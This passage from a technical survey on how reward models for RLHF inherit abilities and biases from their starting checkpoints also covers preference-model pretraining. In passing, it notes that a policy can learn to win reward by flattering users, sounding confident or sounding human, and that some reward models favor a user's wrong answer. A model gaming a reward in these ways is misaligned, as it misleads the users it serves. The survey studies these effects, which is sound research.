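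The category scores suggest that format isn't the main explanation. After training on HelpSteer2, the reward model from Llama base got 93.9% of the Chat items right. If the base model had struggled to read a conversation or to tell where an answer ended, it should have done badly on ordinary chat as well. Unfamiliar formatting may still lower its accuracy on harder items.

Some specific skills also seem to carry over, as Malik and colleagues argued. Their Instructions set includes requests such as ending every sentence with an emoji, which chat models also have to follow. The score rose from 36.2 to 44.4 in both the Llama and Qwen families when the reward model started from the Instruct version. Tülu SFT reached only 38.8, so the size of the benefit depends on what a developer's post-training contained. The large improvement on Ties in both families is harder to explain, because assistants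 aren't normally trained to give equal scores to equally correct answers.

These explanations are hard to separate because post-training changes the format, the topics and the amount of training at once. Neither team ran the cleaner experiment of removing the safety examples from an SFT data set and checking whether the Safety score still rose.

### Does the advantage shrink as comparisons grow?

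A base model's disadvantage as a starting point probably shrinks with more preference data. With about 10,000 examples, starting from Tülu SFT instead of Llama base cut the error rate on RewardBench from 27.1% to 15.8%, a 42% reduction. With 350,000 comparisons, the same change cut the error rate on RewardBench 2 from 35.1% to 31.8%, a 9% reduction. Starting from Llama Instruct instead of base cut the error rate by 38% with the smaller dataset and 23% with the larger one. The benchmarks and losses differ, so we can't use these figures to measure how fast the disadvantage shrinks.

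More comparisons might replace some of what SFT provides on Safety, where the gain from SFT was 20 points in the smaller study and 7 in the larger one. In the larger study, the source of the comparisons mattered about as much as SFT did. The reward model from Tülu SFT scored 81.1 on Safety after training on the Tülu comparisons and 88.0 after training on Skywork's. Presumably a base model can learn from the same comparisons, and so needs less help from SFT when they cover the topic well.

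*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar result for reward models that handle images and text. Some models began with a new scoring head and others with one already trained to tell sentences from worse, edited versions. At 2 billion parameters, the two scored within 0.3 points of each other. At 4 billion, where 2,400 comparisons were too few to reach the best result, the pretrained head scored 7 points higher. The experiment changed only the head, not the language model's starting checkpoint, so it supports the general idea that a better start matters most when comparisons are scarce.

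Adding comparisons may do less to close the gap between two post-trained starting checkpoints. In the runs by Malik and colleagues, Llama Instruct led Tülu SFT by 3.8 points with 80,000 comparisons, 5.9 with 270,000 and 4.6 with 350,000. More comparisons may make up for a missing SFT stage but not for every difference between two developers' models.

### Do reasoning models make better starts?

Generative reward models can also start from a model trained to reason at length. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly of step-by-step reasoning. It first trained the Instruct models on 8,700 written judgments from stronger models, but skipped this step for the reasoning models. It then used reinforcement learning to train both groups to choose better between pairs of answers.

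The better checkpoint to start from depended on model size. At 7 billion parameters, the reward model trained from the Instruct checkpoint averaged 73.9 across three benchmarks, and the one trained from the reasoning checkpoint averaged 69.2. At 14 billion, the model from the reasoning checkpoint scored higher, with 79.6 against 77.8, and at 32 billion the two were nearly equal, at 81.5 and 81.2.

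The results were more consistent within individual benchmarks than on average. Reasoning checkpoints did better at every size on RM-Bench, the most reasoning-intensive of the three benchmarks, while Instruct checkpoints did better at every size on RMB, whose prompts come from real conversations. The gap on RMB was 11 points at 7 billion parameters. Starting from a reasoning checkpoint therefore seems sensible for judging math and code but riskier for ordinary chat, especially with a small model. The extra training on written judgments may have helped the Instruct models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint.

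*REAL* (2026) presents a method for training a language model to grade answers on a numerical scale. The method worked from both base and SFT checkpoints, and a high-quality SFT start could give better results. But ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from after a strong start, because many of the sampled judgments already ended in the correct grade and so earned the same reward. REAL instead bases the reward on the probabilities the model assigns to all the grades, which can still improve when the final grade stays the same.

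A scalar reward model generates no text, so there is less reason to expect it to benefit from reasoning training. The closest evidence comes from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks such as search. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) reports that embedding models were not reliably better when initialized from models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This training left the broad structure of the models' representations largely intact and rearranged finer details. A scalar head takes the same kind of representation as input, so the finding is consistent with the identical averages that Malik and colleagues found before and after Tülu's reinforcement learning stage.

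Nearly all the scores in these comparisons measure accuracy on fixed sets of answers, and a more accurate reward model may still train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some Qwen3 models to reason before judging stories and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings, according to a larger model trained on Reddit votes. The two groups were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Malik and colleagues found a similar reversal among reward models that started from 8-billion-parameter Llama checkpoints. Those that started from Llama Instruct scored highest on the group's benchmark but did a poor job of training a Tülu policy.

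## What abilities and biases does a reward model inherit from its model family?

Reward models trained on the same data differ when they start from different model families. In the largest comparison, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models made more accurate reward models than Llama 3 models of similar size, mostly because they did better on reasoning. Reward models also inherit unintended biases, such as a tendency to score "freedom" above "love". The evidence for inherited skills is stronger than the evidence for inherited values, which comes mainly from one-word answers.

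### Forty chat models on the same data

In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether this choice hurt performance. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 billion to 10 billion parameters, once on HelpSteer2's ratings and once on its comparisons. In each of three size groups, with both types of data, the best reward model started from a Qwen2.5 or Gemma 2 model.

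| Size group | Training data | Best start | Score | Best Llama 3 start | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Ratings | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78.6 | Llama 3.2 1B | 67.8 | 10.8 |
| Under 3 billion | Comparisons | Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.6 | 14.3 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Ratings | Qwen2.5 3B | 80.8 | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Comparisons | Qwen2.5 3B | 70.5 | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.9 | 13.6 |
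| Over 6 billion | Ratings | Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | Llama 3 8B | 84.3 | 3.8 |
| Over 6 billion | Comparisons | Qwen2.5 7B | 76.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7 | 7.4 |

The team reported gains of 3% to 14%, which are differences in percentage points. The smaller gains are the better guide for models above 3 billion parameters, because training on the comparisons was short and unstable. Size also explains part of the 14-point gap, since Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.2 1B.

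Most of Gemma 2 9B's advantage over Llama 3 8B is in Reasoning. With ratings, the reward model from Gemma beat the one from Llama by 13 points in that category and by about 2 on Chat and Safety. On Chat Hard it was about 1 point behind the Llama model, which had the highest score of all 40 models. Developers therefore have a good reason to switch from Llama if they need to judge code and math, but a much weaker one if they need to judge tricky conversations.

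A family's standing also changes from one generation to the next. Reward models built on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter chat models scored 75.2 with Qwen1.5, 81.0 with Qwen2 and 86.5 with Qwen2.5. That 11-point rise exceeds any gap between the leading families at this size. But a newer model can also be a worse starting point, as in Skywork's runs, where Qwen3 8B did worse than the older Llama 3.1 8B.

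### Can ordinary benchmarks predict a good start?

The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so a way to choose a model with less compute would be useful. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the 40 models' results on more than 30 common benchmarks with the reward models' scores. Several benchmarks correlated with those scores at 0.8 or more. The most consistent was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples written to fool language models.

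A high correlation is of limited help to a developer choosing among the best models, because the 40 models include very weak ones. With ratings, the reward models scored between 53.9 and 88.1, and almost any test of ability can separate the bottom of that range from the top, but the best five were within 4 points of one another.

The team therefore also checked how many of the best reward models came from the chat models that led each benchmark. To be shortlisted, a benchmark only had to identify two of the best five reward models and seven of the best ten. Random picks would include about one of the best five and two or three of the best ten. Even the shortlisted benchmarks were unreliable for picking the top few reward models.

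Combining benchmarks worked better. The team used a form of regression that gives unhelpful inputs a weight of zero, and five inputs survived:

- MBPP+ and HumanEval+, which test coding
- ToxiGen, which tests the handling of toxic language
- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions
- the number of parameters

These inputs roughly match what RewardBench measures. Compared with using the single benchmark with the highest correlation, the formula improved the overlap with the true top 5 to 10 by an average of 18 points, or one or two more correct picks. That figure is probably optimistic, because the team fitted the final formula to all 40 models and didn't test it on new ones. The formula may also predict RewardBench scores better than it predicts general usefulness.

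Pretraining data seems to matter as well. Developers rarely disclose theirs, so the team estimated it from the probability each model assigned to a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books. Adding these estimates to the formula cut its average error from 3.2 points to 1.7. However, a more capable model tends to assign higher probability to most documents, whether or not it trained on them. The estimates may therefore have improved the formula partly by measuring general ability.

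### Skills carry over by subject

RewardBench 2 shows more precisely which skills a reward model inherits. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on all their comparisons, the one from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct beat the one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 10 points on math. It also kept up with the one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a model ten times its size, scoring 71.6 to 69.9. Keeping up is a more important result than the lead, which comes to only three questions and could be luck.

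Much of this skill predates Qwen's chat training, since the reward model initialized from the Qwen base model already scored 7 points higher than the one initialized from the Llama base model. Qwen's language models are also strong at math, so the simplest explanation is that the reward model recognizes correct solutions using what the language model had already learned.

Later training can weaken such a skill. When trained only on the Tülu comparisons, the Qwen-based reward model scored 70.5 on math after one pass over the data, 64.5 after two and 61.2 after three. The reward model built from Tülu SFT, which had less of the skill to begin with, stayed between 60.1 and 62.3. More data can also make up for a weaker starting model. Skywork's reward models from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 77.6 and 77.0.

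Other subjects depend less on the family. On Factuality, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models trained on the full data scored between 73 and 77 regardless of family, while the two 70-billion-parameter models scored about 81, so size seems to matter more than family here. On Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question, the choice of training comparisons mattered most. The smaller models scored 71 to 76 after training on Tülu's comparisons and 83 to 94 after training on Skywork's.

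### Do reward models favor their own base model's answers?

Language models used as judges tend to favor their own writing. Malik and colleagues looked for the same bias in reward models, using eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Because reward models use different scales, they used each one's scores to rank the eight answers to each prompt, then averaged the ranks.

The test compares reward models with one another. If Qwen's answers are better, every reward model should rank them highly. The test indicates bias only if Qwen-based reward models rank Qwen's answers higher than Llama-based and Tülu-based reward models do. All three groups favored their own family's answers in this way, and the effect was slight but statistically significant.

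Reward models also ranked Tülu's answers higher when they were trained on the Tülu comparisons, which include answers written by Tülu SFT, than when they were trained on Skywork's comparisons. Within each data source, the models still favored the base model's answers.

In a later study, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found less evidence of this lean. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each of ten language models by calculating how probable the answer was under that model, adjusted for length, and subtracting the median for the other nine. They then correlated the results with the scores from five reward models. The table shows the correlations for three of the reward models and three of the language models.

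| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B style | Llama 3.1 8B style | Qwen3 8B style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Malik and colleagues, from Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

All three reward models gave their highest scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B, though none of them started from that model. The two Skywork models had different starting points but the same training data, and their correlations differ by no more than 0.02, which is within the margin of error. This suggests that reward models learn stylistic preferences mainly from the preference data. However, the method doesn't control for quality, so the answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B may simply have been better.

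The two studies can both be right, because Malik and colleagues trained on at most 350,000 comparisons, and Skywork's 26 million may have erased a slight lean toward the base model. The effect is small either way. Fein and colleagues estimated that the style of any one language model accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, and for 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

### Agency and communion

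A reward model may also inherit a bias toward certain values. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gave an early sign of this. It introduced exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

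Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied this observation systematically in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They borrowed two concepts from psychology, agency and communion, for which psychologists had already compiled and validated dictionaries of words. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers forming and keeping relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship".

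The team tested ten leading open reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma 2. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and compared how the models ranked agency and communion words. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

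These leanings are relative, because even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

The comparison of the ten reward models can't show by itself that the model family causes the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, whereas no Llama-based model has more than 8 billion, so size could also explain it. The sample is also less varied than it looks, because several models come from the same developer and the 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions.

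A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same model family ranked the words higher under both questions. Those scores may therefore reflect how a reward model treats the word itself, rather than a judgment that it is good or bad.

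### Tracing the lean to the language models

If the reward models inherited this lean, the language models they were built from should show it too. Christian and colleagues put the same questions to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and compared the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion nouns. The difference between the families appeared in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, so it existed before either company trained its model to be an assistant.

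The team also compared the families with a formula from the theory of RLHF. When training includes the usual penalty $\beta$ for drifting from the starting policy, the best possible policy satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, $\pi_2$ is the trained one and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Read backwards, the formula turns any two language models into an implicit reward model, the one that would have changed the first into the second.

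The raw ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would write, so the team weighted it by the average of the two models' probabilities. To check the weighted ratio, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and it recovered all ten.

For the step from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring token and "Love" was the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion).

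The gap usually grew with model size. This may reflect stronger values in larger models, or only that larger models put more of their probability on a single answer, which would also widen the measured gap.

How the bias gets into the reward model is still unclear. A reward model lacks the output layer that produces these probabilities. Its scalar head reads the hidden state after the answer word, whereas the word's probability comes from the hidden state before it. The matching pattern suggests that the reward and the probability draw on the same representations, but Christian and colleagues leave testing the mechanism to future work.

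### How much preference data does it take to weaken the lean?

The best evidence that the starting model causes the difference comes from the team's own reward models. The team started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and kept the data and all settings identical. It trained one pair on about 77,000 Skywork comparisons and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection, Unified Feedback.

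With the Skywork data, the gap between the two families was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. It narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stayed roughly constant without closing. The scores moved closer together as the Llama-based model raised its scores for words such as "families" and "marriages" and the Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice".

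The amount of data mattered more than its source. The difference between Llama and Gemma became small only with about 100,000 or more comparisons, over twice as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains. A reward model trained on a small set of careful human comparisons will therefore probably keep some of the starting model's bias.

Even 100,000 comparisons may not be enough to close the gap for other families. In an exploratory test, a reward model built from Qwen2.5 3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the other two models did not close at the largest amount of data, and it seemed to widen with the Skywork comparisons.

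The team also found a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But the training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text and may also have preserved its biases, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary reward models trained on that much data.

The figure of 100,000 could also depend on the training method. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Updating every weight might remove the lean with fewer comparisons, but the team did not test this. Its models also had only 2 billion to 3 billion parameters.

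### What does a one-word test say about real answers?

Policies rarely answer in one word, and when a reward model compares two longer answers, such as explanations of a tax form, differences in accuracy and clarity probably matter far more than a slight bias toward agency. The bias is more likely to matter when answers are equally good but recommend different things, such as whether to take a better job far from one's family. Christian and colleagues did not test such answers or train policies with the reward models.

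One-word answers are also unlike the text that reward models train on, and some of the scores look like noise. After training on the Skywork comparisons, the Qwen-based model gave its highest score to "ERCHANTABILITY", presumably a fragment of "merchantability" from software licenses. The Llama-based model's top five tokens included "groot" and ".SUCCESS". A top score for a license fragment doesn't reflect a meaningful preference about the greatest thing ever, and averages over many words are more trustworthy than the top-scoring tokens.

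The test covers every possible one-token answer, so the result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers chose. The 2025 study also ran an automated search for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns, but answers found this way may not resemble anything a policy would write.

Survey questions test reward models on longer and more natural answers. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the answer choices to questions from US opinion polls and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Some of the bias therefore seems common to reward models in general. The study doesn't show whether the remaining differences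 come from the model family, because the seven models differed in both their starting checkpoints and their preference data.

### Which other biases follow the family?

Fein and colleagues tested two reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but were trained on different data. They also tested two that started from Qwen3 and were trained on the same data as one of the Llama-based models. This overlap allows a rough comparison of the influence of model family and training data.

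The team ran three tests. The first measured how often the reward model favored a wrong answer suggested by the user, on questions it could otherwise get right. The second measured how much accuracy fell when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". The third measured the correlation between the reward model favoring statements of high confidence and getting the question right, where a higher correlation is better.

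| Reward model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 27 points | 0.35 |
| Malik and colleagues, from Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 23 points | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 8B | 24% | 23 points | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, from Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 31 points | 0.07 |

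Agreement with mistaken users depends more on the training than on the family. The two models from Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27 points, while the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models differ by only 7. The penalty for hedging is large in all four models, so changing the starting model is unlikely to remove it. Only the link between confidence and correctness looks like a family trait, since both Llama-based models did better than both Qwen-based ones. With so few models, that could easily be a coincidence.

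Choosing the most accurate reward model won't reliably avoid such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested leading open reward models on safety, ethics and stereotypes. Models that ranked higher on standard benchmarks were also more accurate on social questions with labeled answers, but they weren't less biased about gender or occupation. The leading models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but favored gender and occupational stereotypes. Averaging over all the categories hid this pattern because the opposite tendencies canceled out.

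*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias in a trained reward model can redirect a policy toward another. If a developer stops the reward model from favoring long answers, for example, the policy may learn to earn high scores by flattering the user or sounding more confident. The paper counts inherited values among the known biases of current reward models.

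## How does preference-model pretraining work, and how much human feedback does it save?

A developer can change what a reward model inherits by adding preference-model pretraining (PMP), a stage of training on millions of easily collected comparisons. Anthropic introduced PMP in its 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. With PMP, models above about 1 billion parameters were more accurate after fine-tuning on the same number of comparisons.

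It is harder to estimate how many human comparisons PMP saves when training an assistant, because most of the 2021 tests weren't about assistant conversations and Anthropic's larger 2022 project had no reward model without PMP for comparison.

### A middle stage of training

PMP comes between language-model pretraining and fine-tuning on human comparisons, and it uses a scoring head and the same kind of loss as the fine-tuning. By the time fine-tuning starts, the model has been trained extensively to judge which of two texts is better, so it mostly has to learn how the labelers' preferences differ from those of the websites' users.

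The argument for the extra stage resembles the argument for pretraining itself. People don't write web pages to train language models, but models learn most of what they later need from those pages. Similarly, people vote on forum answers for their own reasons, and their votes record more preferences than any labeling budget could buy.

### Votes and reverted edits

Anthropic built its comparisons from three public sources. The first was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where readers vote on answers and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. Each answer got a score based on its votes $v$:

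$$s = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1+v)\right) + a$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative vote total get a score of −1. Each comparison pairs two answers to the same question, and the higher-scoring one counts as better.

The logarithm keeps very popular answers from dominating. Going from 1 vote to 3 raises the score by one point, and so does going from 31 votes to 63. Rounding removes differences that probably mean little. Answers with 50 and 60 votes both score 6, so neither counts as better.

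The second source was Reddit, where votes again determine which text counts as better. The third was Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor undoes vandalism, the history contains both the damaged passage and the restored one, and the restored one counts as better.

These labels are very noisy. An early answer has more time to collect votes than a later one of the same quality, and a joke can beat a correct explanation on Reddit. Random errors tend to cancel out over millions of comparisons, but systematic ones remain. If voters consistently favor long or confident answers, PMP will teach the reward model to favor them too.

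On the other hand, forum votes come from far more people than a labeling project can hire. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe Anthropic's next assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When the team reviewed its most prolific crowdworkers, about 20 of them had produced some 80% of the data. These workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time.

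### From a ranked pair to two labeled pairs

Before training, Anthropic converted each ranked pair ("answer A is better than answer B") into two new pairs, a step it called binarization.

Suppose someone on Stack Exchange asks how to list the files in a folder with Python, newest first. Answer A gives a line of code that sorts the files by modification time. It has 60 votes, and the asker accepted it, so its score is 6 + 1 = 7. Answer B wrongly claims that Python's ordinary listing function already returns files by date. It has 2 votes and a score of 2.

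The ranked comparison is A over B. Binarization puts a label in front of each answer and produces two comparisons:

| Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|
| GOOD: answer A | BAD: answer A |
| BAD: answer B | GOOD: answer B |

In both rows, the two texts are identical except for the label, and the reward model has to give the higher score to the text with the correct label. Always scoring "GOOD" higher would fail in the second row, where "BAD" is the correct label, so the score has to depend on whether the label fits the answer.

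Binarization doubles the number of comparisons but adds no new human judgment, and it discards some information. Suppose a third answer, C, works but is slow and has a score of 4. It is labeled bad when paired with A and good when paired with B, so the model is trained on contradictory labels for C, even though the original rankings (A over C, C over B) were consistent.

### The loss and the training schedule

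The main loss in the PMP stage is the usual one for comparisons. Anthropic added the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PMP}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(y_c)$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected texts, $y_c$ is the preferred text and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. A comparison gives the model one signal about scoring, however long the texts are, while the next-token loss gives it a signal at every token. The extra term presumably helps the network keep its knowledge of language while it learns its new job. It also means that the model learns to predict text from many question-and-answer pages, so some of the benefit of PMP may come from reading them instead of from the comparisons.

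Every text ends with an end-of-context token, and the score comes from the hidden state at that token. Adding this token improved Anthropic's reward models with or without PMP. It means the model always produces the score at the same dedicated token, rather than at whatever token the text ends with, such as a period or a closing bracket.

Bai and colleagues used a learning rate for PMP that was one tenth of the language-model pretraining rate, and a rate for training on human comparisons that was one hundredth of it. Each stage therefore changed the weights more gently than the one before, which makes a small data set less likely to overwrite what the model learned from a large one. They trained on the data only once in each stage to limit overfitting.

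### What happened at 500 and 5,000 comparisons

The 2021 experiments used seven language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times larger than the last. The team fine-tuned each model with and without PMP and compared accuracy after 500 and 5,000 training pairs. It did this on seven data sets:

- OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries
- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday situation
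- five sets of ethics questions, on everyday morality, justice, duties, virtues and the pleasantness of situations

PMP raised the larger models' accuracy at both 500 and 5,000 pairs. On some sets, it also raised their final accuracy, so it did more than speed up learning. Models with fewer than about 1 billion parameters did not benefit. The paper shows the gains as curves and doesn't give figures for them in the text.

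These results came from data quite unlike the PMP data. Voting for a fix to a Python script is different from judging summaries or questions about justice. The gains are more impressive as a result, because the model must have learned something more general about good and bad text than what makes a good forum answer.

The threshold of 1 billion parameters is uncertain because only three of the seven models were above it, at about 3, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The summarization data may also have contributed to it. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on the same summaries, the learning curves changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggested that this might be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. But all their reward models had gone through PMP, so the change could also have occurred because PMP helps only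 larger models.

Even if the threshold was real in 2021, it might be lower now. Small models probably failed to benefit because they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones well enough to learn from the votes. The threshold presumably depends on this ability, and parameter count is only a rough measure of it. A model with 1 billion parameters today has usually trained on far more text than one that size in 2021.

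### How far do these tests apply to an assistant?

The tests differ from the normal use of a reward model. Of the seven data sets, only the summary set consists of people's choices between two answers to the same request. HellaSwag has one correct ending per question, and the ethics sets contain questions about situations instead of comparisons of an assistant's replies. None of the seven covers the open-ended requests people make to a chatbot.

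The team also mostly tested each model on held-out examples from the same data set it was fine-tuned on. This measures how quickly a model learns a task, but not how well it scores answers unlike those in its training data. A reward model constantly has to score such answers, because the policy's answers change during training. *WorldPM* (2025), which scales PMP to 15 million forum comparisons, criticizes the 2021 work for its small data sets and in-distribution testing. It fine-tunes its own models on 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human comparisons.

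Accuracy on preference tests may also be the wrong measure of what a pretraining stage contributes. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports that POLAR reward models without the pretraining stage remained competitive on these tests but did much worse when used to train a policy. POLAR does not use forum votes, so its result doesn't carry over directly to PMP, but the 2021 tests could have similarly understated PMP's value.

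The starting checkpoint also matters. Anthropic added PMP to base models, but many developers now start from chat checkpoints, which already make more accurate reward models than base models do. PMP and instruction tuning may partly teach the same things, in which case PMP would add less to a chat checkpoint than to a base model.

### What is a point of accuracy worth in human comparisons?

We can convert a gain in accuracy into a saving in labels if we know how fast accuracy rises with more data. Bai and colleagues fitted a rough formula to their helpfulness comparisons. It predicts that a reward model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons is right about 72% of the time. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and by 0.7 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of the number of parameters. If the logarithm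 is natural, doubling the comparisons adds $1.5 \times \ln 2$, or about 1 percentage point, which is close to what OpenAI measured on summaries.

At that rate, if PMP made a reward model 1 point more accurate, it would help about as much as doubling the human data. A 2-point gain would be equivalent to having almost four times as many comparisons. Small gains from better initialization can therefore save a lot of labeling, because additional labels improve accuracy so little.

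This conversion may overstate how many comparisons PMP saves, for two reasons. First, the formula describes models that had all gone through PMP, and accuracy could improve at a different rate without it. If PMP helps most when comparisons are scarce, models without it would start lower and improve faster, so they would need fewer comparisons to make up each missing point. Second, the formula comes from tens of thousands of comparisons, and accuracy usually climbs much faster over the first few hundred. A gain of several points at 500 pairs may correspond to only another thousand labels, which a company can easily afford.

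PMP is most clearly useful to a developer with a few thousand careful comparisons, for example on a specialized subject with few qualified labelers. The 2021 experiments give little guidance for a developer with 100,000 or more comparisons.

### Why did the binarized pairs work better?

The team also ran PMP on the original ranked pairs. In the larger models, PMP on binarized pairs led to higher accuracy, by about 5 points after fine-tuning on 500 comparisons and 2 points after 5,000, averaged over the data sets. The format of the pretraining pairs therefore matters a good deal, though less as the human data grows.

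In other experiments in the same paper, ranked pairs seemed to be better training data, even though they prepared models less well for a new task. When models trained directly on a task, learning from rankings worked much better than imitating good examples, while learning to separate good from bad worked only about as well as imitation.

The proposed explanation is that ranked pairs teach the model a fixed order of preference, which fine-tuning then has to undo. Suppose Stack Exchange voters prefer long, thorough answers, while the people who judge summaries prefer short ones. A model trained on the ranked votes starts out scoring long texts higher, so fine-tuning uses the first summarization comparisons to correct that bias.

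A little algebra shows why binarization avoids the problem. Let $\ell$ be +1 for the label GOOD and −1 for BAD. Any score for a labeled text $y$ can then be split into two parts:

$$r(\ell, y) = u(y) + \ell\, q(y)$$

The first part, $u$, ignores the label, and the second, $q$, measures how much better the text scores with GOOD in front of it than with BAD. For the Python example, the score differences in the two binarized pairs are

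$$r(\text{GOOD}, A) - r(\text{BAD}, A) = 2q(A), \qquad r(\text{BAD}, B) - r(\text{GOOD}, B) = -2q(B)$$

The label-free part $u$ has disappeared from both. Training pushes $q(A)$ up and $q(B)$ down, so the network learns to recognize the qualities voters like, but it isn't trained to score A above B when neither has a label, as it would be with the ranked loss. When the binarized model is later fine-tuned to compare unlabeled summaries, it already recognizes these qualities and can quickly learn whether they should raise or lower the score.

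The team tested this explanation on an artificial task in which models first learned one ranking of a set of items and then had to learn a scrambled version of it. Models that had trained on binarized pairs adapted better than those that had trained on ranked pairs.

This supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how much of the 5-point difference it explains. Preferences are never completely scrambled between real tasks. Forum voters and chatbot users both dislike wrong answers, for example, and a fixed order should be an advantage for learning preferences they share. Binarization should therefore help most when the pretraining comparisons reflect different preferences from the human feedback, and it might even hurt when they reflect the same ones. The 2021 tasks involved summaries, story endings and ethics questions, all very different from Stack Exchange, while the work of an assistant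 that answers technical questions is much closer to it.

### Pairs of human and model text

Anthropic also tried pretraining on comparisons between a text by a person and a text by a language model, always marking the human text as better. Such pairs are easy to produce in any quantity, since any good piece of human writing can serve as the preferred text and a model can write the other. This was an early version of the idea that comparisons for pretraining don't need human votes.

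For the test, the team kept the higher-rated human text from each of its existing pairs and replaced the lower-rated one with a model's response to the same prompt. PMP on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag than PMP on pairs of human texts. It transferred slightly worse to summaries, and there was little difference on the ethics sets.

The large gain on HellaSwag is probably misleading. People wrote the correct endings in that data set, and a language model wrote the incorrect ones. A reward model that has learned to recognize machine-written text can therefore answer many of the questions without judging which ending is plausible. In the summarization set, models wrote most of the texts on both sides, so recognizing machine-written text rarely helps there.

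The same is true in RLHF, where the reward model scores only machine-written answers from a single policy. Telling human writing from machine writing is of little direct use there, and it could do harm if the policy learns to earn reward by sounding human instead of by being correct.

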